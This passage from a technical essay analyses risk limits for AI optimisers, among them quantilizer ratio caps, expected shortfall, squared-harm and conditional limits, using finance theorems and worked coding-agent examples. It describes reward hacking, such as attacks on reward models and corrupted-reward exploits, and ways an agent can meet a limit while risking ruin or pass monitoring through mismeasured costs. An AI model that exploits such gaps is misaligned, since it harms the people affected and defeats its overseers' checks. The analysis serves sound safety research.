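Zhang and colleagues also trained a small language model on a reward that they had made heavy-tailed by raising its size to a power of up to 10. They used the score from a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. With a KL penalty, this score rose at first and then collapsed as training moved the policy further from where it started. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. They found a similar contrast when the policy could attack the reward model with meaningless strings of tokens. However, they used the same penalty coefficient for every order, and Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises. The higher-order runs therefore had a penalty at least as heavy as the KL runs for the same policy, which may explain some of their stability.

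### The four actions under each limit

The coding agent example shows what the limits do when costs are known and when they are not. Each row of the table gives the policy with the highest mean proxy reward within the limit.

| Limit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (maximiser) | 10 | 100,000 |
| KL divergence at most ln 10 | 2.40 | 563 |
| Ratio cap of 10 (0.1-quantilizer) | 2.1 | 109 |
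| ES of cost at 10% at most 109, correct costs | 2.01 | 19.9 |
| The same ES limit, novel action's cost measured as 1 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Ratio cap and ES limit together, with the same error | 1.92 | 19.09 |

With correct costs, the expected-shortfall limit gives up about 4% of the quantilizer's proxy reward and reduces true cost by more than four-fifths. The policy under this limit is careless 99% of the time and ruinous 1% of the time, which the limit allows because the measurements show that a careless patch costs only 10. The ratio cap treats careless and ruinous actions alike, so it stops the agent from being careless more than 90% of the time, which would do little harm, but lets it be ruinous 10% of the time, which does a lot. Neither limit implies the other. Under the expected-shortfall limit, the careless action has a density ratio of 11, which exceeds the cap, while the quantilizer's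 expected shortfall at 10% is 1,000, far above the limit of 109.

If the costs are correct, we can do even better by requiring the policy's expected shortfall to be no higher than the reference's at every tail fraction, from 100% down to zero. Burzoni and colleagues show that limits of this kind amount to second-order stochastic dominance, so every risk-averse judge would find the new policy's losses at least as acceptable as the reference's. The best such policy for the coding agent is careless 99.8% of the time and ruinous the other 0.2%. Its proxy reward is 2.00, compared with 1.11 for the reference, at the same mean true cost of 11.8.

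The expected-shortfall limit depends on measured costs. If a classifier that has never seen the novel action scores its cost as 1, the limit has no effect, and the agent takes the novel action every time. The measured expected shortfall would be 1, well below the limit of 109, so monitoring would not reveal the problem. The ratio cap still rules out the novel action because it doesn't depend on costs.

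Together the two limits cover for each other to some extent. Let ĉ be the measured cost, and call the amount by which it falls short of the true cost the understatement, counting zero where the measurement is correct or too high. The understatement is itself a cost that is never negative, so the ratio cap applies to it as to any other. A policy that obeys both limits therefore satisfies

E_π[c] ≤ L + E_γ[understatement]/q.

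The average understatement over the reference's actions is what matters, and the novel action contributes nothing to that average. In the last row of the table, the agent is careless 90% of the time, ordinary 9% and ruinous 1%, just as it would be with perfect measurements. This protection lowers the proxy reward from 2.01 to 1.92.

Combining the two bounds helps less if the measurement error concerns an action the reference policy occasionally takes. Suppose the ruinous action is the one with a measured cost of 1, and the novel action's cost is measured correctly. Under the expected-shortfall limit alone, the agent does something ruinous almost every time, and its mean true cost is about 1,011. With the cap as well, it behaves like the 0.1-quantilizer, and its mean true cost is 109. The measurements then contribute nothing, but the cap's worst-case bound still holds.

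Finance has a similar pairing. *On the shortfall risk control* (Barski, 2014) adds a limit on the shortfall to quantile hedging and requires that it hold with certainty. This removes the risk of bankruptcy that the usual solutions carry. Unlike a ratio cap, this limit still requires knowing the size of the loss in each state.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) proposes a policy for language models that combines a cost filter with a penalty on concentration. The policy may use only answers that a learned cost measure accepts. It maximizes the average reward, clipped to a fixed range, minus a penalty on the average squared density ratio relative to the filtered reference. The best policy has a density ratio of (r − λ)/b where r exceeds a cut-off λ. Here r is the clipped reward and b sets the strength of the penalty. The paper shows that λ is at least the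 lowest reward minus b, so no density ratio exceeds 1 + (range of rewards)/b. Clipping and the squared penalty together therefore cap the density ratio.

With a range of 9 and b = 1, for instance, the cap is 10 relative to the filtered reference. If the filter accepts only 1% of the original model's answers, each accepted answer is 100 times as probable in the filtered reference as in the original model, so the cap relative to the original model is 1,000. A harmful answer that the filter wrongly accepts could then be 1,000 times as common as before. The order of the two steps therefore matters when a designer works out how much protection the cap provides.

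## How an optimiser can respect an expected-shortfall limit and still risk ruin

An expected-shortfall limit fails when losses are measured badly wrong, as they were for the coding agent's novel action, but it can also fail when every loss is measured correctly. In *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, Armstrong and Brigo (2017) studied a trader who hardly minds a large loss getting larger. They proved that in many standard market models, an expected-shortfall limit does not lower the highest expected utility this trader can reach.

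A trader who bankrupts a bank loses a job and a reputation, and would lose no more if the bank's losses were twice as large. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky also found that people who avoid risk when they stand to gain often seek it when they stand to lose. Economists describe this with an *S-shaped utility*, which flattens in both directions, so each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before.

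### The two-value payoff

The theorem assumes a complete market with finely divisible states and a state price that has no maximum. The trader has a fixed budget and must keep expected shortfall at tail fraction β at or below L. For large enough losses, the trader's utility u(x) stays above −c|x|^s, where c is positive and s is between 0 and 1, so disutility grows more slowly than the loss. Under these conditions, the trader can get as close as desired to the highest value u can take, whether or not the limit applies.

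The proof uses a payoff with only two values, a gain G in almost every state and a loss D in a disaster with a small probability ε. If ε is less than β, the tail contains the disaster and a good many ordinary gains, so the expected shortfall is

(εD − (β − ε)G) / β.

Setting this equal to L gives the largest loss the limit allows:

D = (βL + (β − ε)G) / ε.

Suppose the limit requires the worst 5% of outcomes to average no less than −1, so that L = 1. If the trader gains 100 except in a disaster with probability 0.01%, the disaster can lose 50,400 without breaking the limit. It contributes a loss of 0.01% × 50,400 = 5.04 to the tail, and the other 4.99% of cases contribute gains of 4.99. The net loss is 0.05, which averages to 1 over the 5% tail.

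The loss in a disaster grows as the disaster becomes rarer. The table uses a fixed gain of 100 and an assumed utility for the trader of √x for a gain of x and −2√x for a loss of x.

| Probability of disaster | Loss in the disaster | Expected shortfall at 5% | Trader's mean utility | Mean squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 405 | 1 | 9.498 | 1,640 |
| 0.01% | 50,400 | 1 | 9.954 | 254,000 |
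| 0.0001% | 5,049,900 | 1 | 9.995 | 25.5 million |

From the second row to the third, the loss becomes a hundred times larger and a hundred times less likely, but the trader minds it only about ten times as much. Mean utility therefore approaches 10, the utility of a certain gain of 100, and would approach a higher value if G were larger.

The trader still has to afford the payoff. A gain in almost every state costs money, and the trader raises that money by selling the disaster, which means promising to pay others in the states where they most want to be paid. If z is the average state price in the disaster, the whole payoff costs

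G − βz(G + L).

At β = 5% and z = 20, the payoff costs −L whatever the size of the gain, so the trader receives L for taking on the position. When z is above 20, a larger gain makes the payoff cheaper. If state prices have no maximum, some disaster is rare enough and has a high enough state price to push z above 20, and the trader can then afford a gain of any size.

In the nuclear operator's market, the crisis had a state price of exactly 20. A trader there could sign a contract that would pay them €1 million in the other two states and lose them €49,000,050 in the crisis. The contract's expected shortfall at 5% would be €1, and the trader would be paid €1 to sign it.

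### How dear a disaster has to be

A sequel, *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2019), proved that this threshold is exact. It considers the worst trader a risk manager could face, who counts every gain in full and ignores every loss. In a complete market with finely divisible states, an expected-shortfall limit at tail fraction β fails to restrain this trader exactly when the state price reaches 1/β with positive probability. The threshold is 20 when β is 5%, 40 when it is 2.5% and 100 when it is 1%.

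The same 1/β caps the weights in the dual form of expected shortfall. If no state price exceeds 1/β, the pricing probabilities are one of the permitted reweightings of the real-world probabilities. A portfolio's average loss under the pricing probabilities is then at most L, so nobody can be paid more than L to hold it.

The limit can fail because expected shortfall scales in proportion to the size of the position. Suppose a position costs nothing, has an expected shortfall of zero or less, and sometimes makes a gain. However many times larger the position becomes, it still costs nothing and its expected shortfall is still zero or less. Armstrong and Brigo show that a limit based on any coherent risk measure fails if and only if the market contains a position like this.

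It is less clear how often real markets contain one. In the one-year share market used earlier, where the expected excess return is 0.4 times the volatility, a disaster with an average state price of 20 has a probability of about 1 in 50 trillion. The theorem holds in that model, but nobody knows the price of such a remote event. For assets with normally distributed returns that can be bought and held but not repackaged, the limit at 1% fails only if the expected excess return exceeds 2.665 times the volatility, which Armstrong and Brigo call unrealistic over a year or less.

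Options are a harder test of the limit because a trader can combine them into almost any payoff. Armstrong and Brigo took the quoted buying and selling prices of S&P 500 options on five days in February 2014 and looked for the smallest tail fraction at which a free position could defeat the limit. That fraction ranged from below 0.01% to 0.39% under a model fitted to past returns, and was below 0.01% on all five days under a model fitted to the option prices. A position that meets the limit at one tail fraction also meets it at every larger one, so by these estimates a free position could have defeated a limit set at the 2.5% used in bank regulation on every one of those days.

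The estimates are rough. For the same day, one run of the first model gave less than 0.01% and another gave 0.29%, and both models assume that a trader can scale up a position without moving prices. But the calculation allows for the gap between buying and selling prices, so an idealised market can't be the whole explanation.

### When a risk limit leaves no best portfolio

If a trader can always do better by taking a larger position, the optimisation problem has no solution and is called *ill-posed*. Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan (2025), in *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection*, show that this can happen even in a simple case, where an investor maximises expected profit by borrowing money to buy a bond that may default. Suppose each bond costs €1, pays €1.02 if all goes well, and pays €0.10 if the issuer defaults, which has a probability of 0.1%. With no interest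 on the loan, the investor gains 2 cents or loses 90 cents per bond. At a tail fraction of 5%, the possible loss contributes 0.09 cents and the gains contribute 0.098 cents, so the tail average is a small profit. Borrowing more increases that profit, so the limit never binds, even though an investor with a million bonds would lose €900,000 in a default.

This investor cares how large a loss is, counting a loss of €2 as exactly twice as bad as a loss of €1. Baggiani and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a solution exists in every market without free profits if either the investor's utility or the risk measure is *sensitive to large losses*. This means that any position that can lose money, once scaled up enough, has negative utility (for a utility) or positive risk (for a risk measure). If neither is sensitive, there is some market in which permitted portfolios drive utility as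 high as it can go.

For example, let utility be x^a for a gain of x and −x^b for a loss of x, with both powers between 0 and 1. If b is greater than a, large losses outweigh large gains, and the problem has a solution even without a risk limit. If b is no greater than a, the risk limit must ensure that a solution exists. Limits on value at risk and expected shortfall don't ensure this in every market, but a limit on *entropic risk* does, because entropic risk is based on the average of an exponential function of the loss, and exponentials grow faster than any power.

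Baggiani and colleagues don't conclude that expected shortfall is unsuitable, since a particular market may not contain the positions that make the limit ineffective. If returns are normal, checking for them only requires comparing the best available ratio of excess return to volatility with a threshold, which is 2.06 at a tail fraction of 5%. But a designer who relies on such positions being absent has to know the market.

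### Testing the premises on an AI optimiser

The theorem's four main premises are that the trader barely cares how large a loss is, state prices have no upper bound, the trader can build any payoff, and losses can be of any size. An AI system trained on a proxy reward fits some of these premises better than others.

If a proxy doesn't measure some kind of harm, its score stays the same however bad that harm is. The theorem doesn't require the score to be constant in this way. A trader still minds a larger loss a little, and the coding agent's proxy rises with harm.

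The theorem's premise about prices has no exact counterpart in AI. A trader accepts losses in disasters to pay for gains in other outcomes, but an AI system has no such budget to balance. The closest equivalent of a state price is the proxy reward a system gains per unit of expected harm, and no one has shown that this ratio is unlimited for any real task. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that an expected-shortfall limit is useless for AI.

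Whether a system can build any payoff depends on which actions are available to it. It can take a ruinous action with any probability, but if it does so once in 10,000 tries, it gets the extra proxy reward only once in 10,000 tries. The trader's payoff is more dangerous because the trader gains nearly every time. To copy it, a system needs actions that usually go well and occasionally go very badly. Many shortcuts are like this, such as skipping a backup, leaving out a test or giving a program more access than it needs.

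Some evidence from finance suggests that whether an expected-shortfall limit works depends on which payoffs are available. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, consider a trader who can hold only a share and a bond, and whose expected shortfall a risk manager checks at every moment. If the limit is strict enough for the share's return and volatility, it restrains the trader by capping the position. They argue that the limit fails if the trader can also buy derivatives, because a series of risky options can pass every check while the trader's utility rises without bound.

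An AI system's possible losses have a maximum, but it may be too high to be reassuring. A more important difference is that the trader's limit counts gains as well as losses. It allowed a loss of 50,400 because gains elsewhere in the tail cancelled most of it. If the limit applies only to harm, without subtracting benefits, a disaster with a probability of 0.01% can cause harm of at most 500.

Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024) show in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* that expected shortfall is not sensitive to large losses in general, although it is when positions can only lose. Their results imply that the worst case is the only coherent risk measure that is sensitive in general. They also doubt that gains should count at all when the aim is to protect people who have no share in them. If a bank defaults, the large profit it would have made in other outcomes does not protect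 its depositors, and people harmed by an AI system are in much the same position.

A limit on the cost gap, which is the policy's cost minus the reference's, again lets gains offset losses. Suppose the reference always costs 100, while a new agent costs nothing except in one case in 10,000, when it costs 50,500. The gap is −100 almost always and 50,400 in the disaster, the same numbers as in the trader example, so its expected shortfall at 5% is 1. Counting the gap as zero whenever the agent does better than the reference would prevent this offsetting and raise the expected shortfall to about 101.

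Even a limit on harm alone can permit ruin. If harm occurs less often than β and is zero otherwise, expected shortfall is the mean harm divided by β. With β = 5% and a limit of 1, a disaster's probability times its harm can be at most 0.05. Suppose skipping a backup makes every job faster but destroys a company's data once in a million jobs, a harm of 40,000. The expected shortfall is 0.8, so the limit allows an agent to skip the backup every time. It also allows a disaster that is a thousand times worse and a thousand times rarer, because the expected shortfall is the same. The same was true of the nuclear operator's crisis under the linear-loss limit.

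### Limiting a concave utility

Armstrong and Brigo propose replacing expected shortfall with a limit on expected utility, using the risk manager's utility instead of the trader's. This utility should be *concave*, which here means that each further unit of loss counts for at least as much as the one before. Their main example ignores gains and gives a loss of x a utility of −x^r, with r greater than 1. With r = 2, this limits the mean squared loss. In the table of two-value payoffs, the mean squared loss rises from 1,640 to 25.5 million while expected shortfall stays at 1.

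The reason it works is that it limits how much money a trader can raise by promising losses. If Y is the size of the loss and Z the state price, the trader raises E[ZY], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E[ZY] ≤ √( E[Z²] × E[Y²] ).

In the one-year share market, E[Z²] is 1.17, so a trader whose mean squared loss is at most 1 can raise at most about 1.08, however rare and deep the losses are. Limiting the mean of the loss raised to any power r > 1 also caps the funds raised if the mean of Z^(r/(r − 1)) is finite, as it always is in the Black–Scholes model. Even with r = 1.1, the trader can raise only about 2.23. With limited funds to spend on gains, the trader can't achieve unlimited utility unless gains are unrealistically cheap.

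In their sequel, Armstrong and Brigo extend this to markets with finitely many assets and linear prices, complete or not. If the penalty for losses eventually grows faster than any linear function, the utility limit fails only when the market offers a risk-free profit. They also show that scaling up a position that gets around an expected-shortfall limit drives the risk manager's expected utility to minus infinity. In the earlier paper, they concede that "infinitely bad" would probably mean only very bad in a real market.

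A limit on mean squared harm would distinguish the two shortcuts. Skipping the backup has a mean squared harm of 1,600, while the shortcut whose disaster is a thousand times worse and a thousand times rarer has one of 1.6 million. Unlike an expected-shortfall limit, this limit still holds when an agent randomly mixes two policies that meet it. But squaring magnifies measurement errors. If a classifier scores a harm of 40,000 as 400, it understates the squared harm by a factor of 10,000.

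### Limits at every tail fraction

Another partial repair is to limit expected shortfall at more than one tail fraction. Adding a limit at 1% to the one at 5% would stop the trader's payoff of 100 or −50,400, whose expected shortfall is 405 at 1%, 4,950 at 0.1% and 50,400 at 0.01%. However, the trader can get around the 1% limit in the same way, with a rarer disaster and a state price of 100 instead of 20. This works against any finite list of tail fractions, because the trader can hide losses in events rarer than the smallest fraction.

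Burzoni and colleagues define *adjusted expected shortfall* as the largest amount by which a position's expected shortfall exceeds its allowance at any tail fraction. If g(β) is the allowance, this is

max over β of { ES_β(X) − g(β) }.

The measure is also the amount of capital that would bring the position within every limit. In an example using S&P 500 and NASDAQ returns, it is either expected shortfall at 5% or expected shortfall at 1% with 0.01 subtracted, whichever is larger. This matches ordinary expected shortfall most of the time but is visibly higher in the crises of 2000, 2008 and 2020.

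When the allowance at each tail fraction is a benchmark's own expected shortfall, meeting all the limits is equivalent to second-order stochastic dominance, as noted earlier. The proof starts from the expected excess of a loss X over a threshold t, which is

E[(X − t)⁺] = max over β of β × (ES_β(X) − t).

The product β × ES_β(X) is what the worst fraction β of cases contributes to the mean loss. If we subtract a threshold t from each loss in the tail, this contribution is largest when the tail contains all the losses above t and none below it, and it then equals the expected excess over t. So if X's expected shortfall is no higher than the benchmark's at every tail fraction, its expected excess is no higher at every threshold. The converse follows from the minimisation formula for expected shortfall. A risk-averse person's loss function is a weighted mix of such excesses, plus a linear term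 if needed, so no risk-averse person prefers the benchmark. Some researchers have also applied stochastic dominance to language-model training.

As the tail fraction shrinks to zero, expected shortfall approaches the largest possible loss. A benchmark that never loses more than 1,000 therefore rules out every loss above 1,000, however rare. If the benchmark's losses have no maximum, the allowance still limits how far a trader can scale up a position that can lose money. At some tail fraction, the position's expected shortfall is positive, and it grows with the position until it exceeds the allowance at that fraction.

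The designer needs more data for this, since an allowance at 0.01% depends on the reference policy's worst one in 10,000 cases. The policy's measured costs must also be accurate that far into the tail.

A developer could also get around the limits by splitting a system into several agents. Burzoni and colleagues prove that dividing a position optimally among n holders, each with the same allowance, has the same effect as multiplying the allowance by n. Replacing one agent with ten could therefore permit ten times the tail loss, unless the ten shared a single limit. Armstrong and Brigo don't consider stricter limits for larger institutions unfair, since larger institutions should be able to manage risk better.

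### What the ratio cap adds

If the engineers never skip the backup, a ratio cap stops the agent from ever skipping it. If they skip it in 5% of jobs, a cap of 10 lets the agent skip it in up to half of jobs, however much harm losing a database would do. A trader's risk manager has no direct equivalent of this cap, because a trader chooses the payoff in each state but can't change how likely the states are.

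The cap can't rule out a shortcut that every engineer takes. A limit on squared harm can, provided that someone has measured the harm.

### Payoffs that look like lottery tickets

An optimiser may push outcomes to extremes even when the problem has a solution. Lelong, Maume-Deschamps and Thevenot (2025), in *A Martingale approach to continuous Portfolio Optimization under CVaR like constraints*, maximise an investor's mean wealth while limiting how far the worst tail can fall below that mean. Final wealth must lie between zero and a maximum B. For a fixed threshold m, the optimal wealth is B in the states where a payoff is cheapest to buy, m in the middle states, and zero in the most expensive ones.

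This happens because everything in the problem is a straight line or a pair of straight lines. Let λ be the penalty rate for the risk limit and η the one for the budget. In a state with price Z, the investor chooses wealth v to minimise

(λ − 1 + ηZ)v + (λ/β)(m − v)⁺.

The graph has a single bend, at m, so its lowest point is at zero, at m or at B. Once the state price passes a cut-off, the investor switches from keeping m to losing everything. The problem is well-posed, but only the floor at zero stops the loss from growing.

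Adding a quadratic penalty kv²/2, with k positive, removes these jumps by turning the straight lines into curves. Wealth then falls gradually as the state price rises, apart from a flat stretch at m, instead of dropping suddenly to ruin. Hu, Pesenti and Shi (2026), in *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints*, allow quadratic terms in a much more general setting. They prove that an optimal strategy exists even in an incomplete market, and that it is unique if the costs are strictly convex.

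Their proof requires convex costs and bounded trading positions. Convexity excludes the trader with S-shaped utility, and the bound prevents anyone from scaling up a position indefinitely. As Baggiani and colleagues point out, a bound on trading can guarantee a solution, but it then serves the purpose intended for the risk limit.

Policies for AI systems tend towards extremes in the same way. At a fixed threshold, both the mean proxy reward and the expected-shortfall limit are linear in the action probabilities, so at least one optimal policy uses at most two actions, however many are available. The coding agent's optimal policy under the expected-shortfall limit used only the careless and ruinous actions. The penalty on the average squared density ratio described earlier avoids this by spreading probability over every action that scores above its cut-off.

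## Limits over many steps

A coding agent may make hundreds of choices in one job, and a fund may have to pay bills on many dates. A limit that works for a single step can permit far more harm over an *episode*, the sequence of steps from the start of a task to its end. How much more depends on whether the limit covers each step or the whole episode, and on whether it accounts for what has happened so far.

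### How ratio caps compound

An episode's density ratio is the product of the density ratios of its steps. If an agent quantilizes each step separately at q, each ratio can be as high as 1/q, so after n steps the episode's ratio can reach (1/q)ⁿ. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, that is 10¹⁰. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so quantilizing every token of a 500-token answer at the same q could make some answers 10⁵⁰⁰ times as probable.

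Quantilizing each step separately keeps each step's expected harm to at most 1/q times the reference's. The same bound holds for the total if the harms add up and no step affects the situations that follow. It can fail for harms that need several unusual steps together. Suppose engineers switch off the alerts in 10% of jobs, give themselves wider access in 10% and skip the review in 10%, independently of one another. Any one or two of these shortcuts do no harm, but all three together cause a harm of 10,000. The proxy reward is the number of shortcuts, since each saves time.

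| Policy | Takes all three shortcuts | Mean proxy reward | Mean true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 0.1% | 0.3 | 10 |
| 10% quantilizer on each step | 100% | 3 | 10,000 |
| 10% quantilizer on whole episodes | 1% | 1.29 | 100 |

Quantilizing whole episodes keeps the ratio at 10, but the designer has to sample and rank an average of ten complete episodes for each one used. This requires a simulator, because an agent can't try an action like deleting a real database and then undo it if the episode isn't chosen. If the environment is random, the designer should rank complete plans, which say what to do in every situation, by their expected proxy reward. Ranking finished episodes would partly select for luck that the agent can't reproduce.

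Splitting an episode's cap evenly between its steps leaves little room for selection. A cap of 10 over ten steps allows a ratio of only 1.26 at each step, and over 1,000 steps it allows 1.0023. An episode quantilizer spends the allowance unevenly. Where the agent's own actions are the only source of randomness, it takes action a after history h with probability

γ(a | h) × v(h, a) / v(h),

where v is the chance that the episode would end in the top fraction q if the reference policy took over from that point. In the example, the quantilizer takes the first shortcut 43% of the time, a ratio of 4.3. If it does so, it takes the second 23% of the time, which brings the product of the ratios to 10. It then has nothing left to spend, and it takes the third shortcut 10% of the time, just as the engineers do. A system that could estimate v accurately would not need to sample whole episodes, but v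 depends on rare events and is hard to estimate.

Another approach caps the time an agent spends in each state. It applies to a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *quantilal* policy maximises expected reward minus the worst hidden penalty consistent with what the designer knows, which is that the penalty adds up over the states visited and averages at most 1 under the reference. The worst case puts the whole penalty on the state whose share of the agent's time has grown by the largest factor, so the policy maximises

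mean reward − η × (largest ratio of the agent's time share to the reference's),

where η is the weight on the penalty. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proves that an algorithm can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time if rewards lose value at a constant rate over time. The states must record whatever makes an action harmful, though. If they don't record earlier shortcuts, no state corresponds to having taken all three, and the penalty can't represent that harm. If they record the whole history, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and a fast algorithm in the number of states is no longer fast.

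### Quantilizing with a corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reduces a long task to a single choice of which state to stay in. The agent moves between N states with true rewards from 0 to 1, but in up to k of those states it observes the wrong reward. For example, a cleaning robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

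The agent wanders until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the states must have a true reward of at least δ, and the agent must be able to reach any state and remain in it. Everitt and colleagues admit that real environments seldom let an agent remain wherever it likes. Under these assumptions, its average true reward in the long run is at least

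δ × (1 − k / ((1 − δ)N)),

because at least (1 − δ)N states pass the threshold and at most k of them are corrupt. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(k/N), which guarantees (1 − √(k/N))². If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, this is about 0.94. An agent that maximises observed reward can end up with almost nothing under the same assumptions, and so can one that uses Bayesian reasoning to correct for the corruption.

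This is the single-step cost bound, but the reference picks a state uniformly at random. The argument therefore relies on corrupt states being rare rather than on human behaviour being safe.

Quantilization is harder to extend to tasks where the agent has to keep moving. Sampling from the policies with high observed reward can fail because many of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state by different routes. Everitt and colleagues therefore assign each policy its own set of states, each of which contributes enough to that policy's reward, and choose each policy with probability proportional to the size of its set. The guarantee is weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states, and they describe the method as unsuitable for practical use.

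The simple agent was tested on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives average true reward over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement-learning method, and softmax is a version that chooses actions more randomly.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice among tiles above δ |
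|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

All three thresholds select the same tiles, so the threshold should make no difference. With two or four goal tiles, the results are close to what choosing evenly would earn. With one goal tile, they are well below that at the two higher thresholds, which suggests that the program didn't choose evenly there. The theorem doesn't cover any of these grids, because too many tiles have low rewards. Results also varied a lot between runs, as expected from an agent that makes one random choice and keeps to it.

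### Three limits for several dates

Limits on losses raise a similar question about the unit they cover. In *Hedging under multiple risk constraints*, Jiao, Klopfenstein and Tankov (2013) study the nuclear operator's problem with several payment dates. They look for the cheapest fund in a complete market, as in the one-date problem, and compare three ways to limit its losses. Let Lₖ be the loss function applied to the gap between the fund and the benchmark on date k, and let αₖ be the allowance for that date.

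- The *start limit* requires E[Lₖ] ≤ αₖ for each date, with every mean calculated at the outset.
- The *conditional limit* requires E[Lₖ | everything known at date k − 1] ≤ αₖ, whatever has happened by then.
- The *worst-date limit* requires E[max over k of (Lₖ − αₖ)] ≤ 0, again calculated at the outset.

Suppose the fund must hold 100 on the first date. On that date the operator learns whether the second benchmark will be 80 or 120, which are equally likely. Loss is linear, both allowances are 5, and market prices match real-world chances.

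| Limit | Fund if the benchmark falls to 80 | Fund if it rises to 120 | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 110 | 100 |
| Conditional | 90 | 115 | 102.5 |
| Worst date | 95 | 115 | 105 |
| No shortfall allowed | 100 | 120 | 110 |

Under the start limit, the fund is 10 short on the second date if the benchmark rises, which averages to 5 because the benchmark rises only half the time. The conditional limit doesn't allow this averaging, because by the second date the operator knows which benchmark applies. In effect, the start limit lets the operator divide the allowance between branches in any way that averages to α, while the conditional limit gives every branch the same allowance. If the benchmark could only rise and the allowances stayed equal, all three limits would require the same size of fund, because only the last date would determine it.

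Jiao and colleagues state that the required capital always rises from the start limit to the conditional limit to the worst-date limit. The conditional limit does require at least as much capital as the start limit, since any fund that meets the conditional limit also meets the start limit. The worst-date limit requires at least as much as the conditional limit for two dates with linear loss and neutral prices, but it can require less when state prices differ. Suppose the benchmark is 100 on both dates, each allowance is 1, and the first date reveals one of two equally likely states with pricing probabilities of 20% and 80%. The conditional limit allows a shortfall of at most 1 in each state on the second date, so the fund costs 99. The worst-date limit allows an average shortfall of 1 across the two states, so the fund can fall 2 short in the state with the 80% pricing probability and cover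 the other in full, at a cost of 100 − 0.8 × 2 = 98.4.

A *stopping time* is a rule for when to stop that uses only what has happened so far, such as "stop at the first loss". Jiao and colleagues prove that, under the conditional limit, the expected total loss between any two stopping times is at most the expected sum of the allowances over that period. This is because on each date it is already known whether the next date falls between the two stopping times, and the limit keeps the next date's expected loss within its allowance. The bound therefore still holds if an auditor starts counting when something looks suspicious and stops whenever they like.

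The conditional limit is also easier to compute, because the capital needed can be calculated backward from the last date, one date at a time. The published version, *Hedging under multiple risk constraints* (2017), focuses on this limit and extends it to incomplete markets. In a Black–Scholes market with the loss functions it examines, the cheapest strategy before the last date is to secure the capital that later limits will require and add an option-like payoff where the current limit needs more. *Dual Representation of the Cost of Designing a Portfolio* (Bouveret, 2019) also compares limits set at the outset with limits set at each date for the next, using quantile hedging.

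### One dangerous branch

The difference between these limits can matter more for an AI agent than a few per cent of capital. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of working on a test copy of a database and a 1% chance of working on the live one, and learns which in its first step. It does no harm in that step or on the test copy, but if the database is live, its second step causes a harm of 100. The allowance is 1 per step.

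The agent meets the start limit because its mean harm in the second step is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which equals the allowance. Once it knows the database is live, its expected harm is 100 times the allowance, so it fails the conditional limit. It passes the worst-step version because harm is 1 below the allowance in 99% of episodes and 99 above it in the other 1%, which averages to zero. If an auditor had started counting when the agent opened the live database, only the conditional limit would have protected the people whose data it held.

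The conditional limit can also permit a policy that the worst-step limit forbids. Suppose the allowance is 1 and each step has a 1% chance of a harm of 100, regardless of earlier steps. The conditional mean is then always 1, which is within the allowance. But 1.99% of two-step episodes contain at least one such harm, so the mean harm from the worst step in each episode is 1.99, which exceeds it. A designer needs the conditional limit to guard against harm in a recognisable situation, but something closer to the worst-step limit if the concern is that any step in a long job may go wrong.

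A ratio cap on whole episodes protects the live database if the reference policy causes little harm there. The agent doesn't affect which database it gets, so the cap also applies to its behaviour on each one. If the engineers' mean harm on the live database is 2, a cap of 10 limits the agent's mean harm there to 20.

### When a limit conflicts with itself

A further problem is that expected shortfall depends on when it is measured, because the worst 5% of all episodes differ from the worst 5% of those still possible. The agent above has an expected shortfall of 20 at the start, but 100 once it knows that the database is live. Conversely, in the earlier coin toss between two policies, a check after the toss would pass, but a check before it would fail.

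The best plan can change as well. Suppose 5% of jobs damage some records, causing a loss of 50, and the others cause no loss. After damage, the agent can restore a backup, which adds a loss of 20, or try a quick repair, which usually adds nothing but has a 10% chance of adding 150.

| Action after damage | ES at 5% before the job | ES at 5% once damage has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the backup | 70 | 70 |
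| Try the quick repair | 65 | 200 |

Before the job, the worst 5% of cases are exactly those with damage, so only their mean cost matters, and the quick repair has the lower mean. After the damage, the worst 5% of cases under the quick repair are all failed repairs. An agent that minimises expected shortfall would therefore plan to try the repair, then choose the other action once the damage had happened. If expected shortfall is limited to 67, only the repair is acceptable at the start, and neither action is acceptable if the limit applies again after the damage.

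Han, Liu and Yu (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions*, call this time inconsistency and correct it with the threshold formula for expected shortfall. For a fixed threshold t, the agent minimises the expected excess of its total cost over t. This is an ordinary mean, so the agent can plan one step at a time as long as it remembers its costs so far. An outer search then finds the best t. With t = 50, the expected excess after damage is 20 for restoring and 15 for repairing, so the agent still chooses to repair. Jiao and colleagues also fix thresholds for a fund with an expected-shortfall limit on each date.

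This makes the plan consistent but not safe in every branch, because the agent still goes ahead with a repair whose expected shortfall, measured at that moment, is 200. Whether that is acceptable depends on who bears the harm. A company that runs thousands of jobs and pays for all the damage may reasonably care about the tail across jobs, but a customer whose records have just been damaged has only one job at stake.

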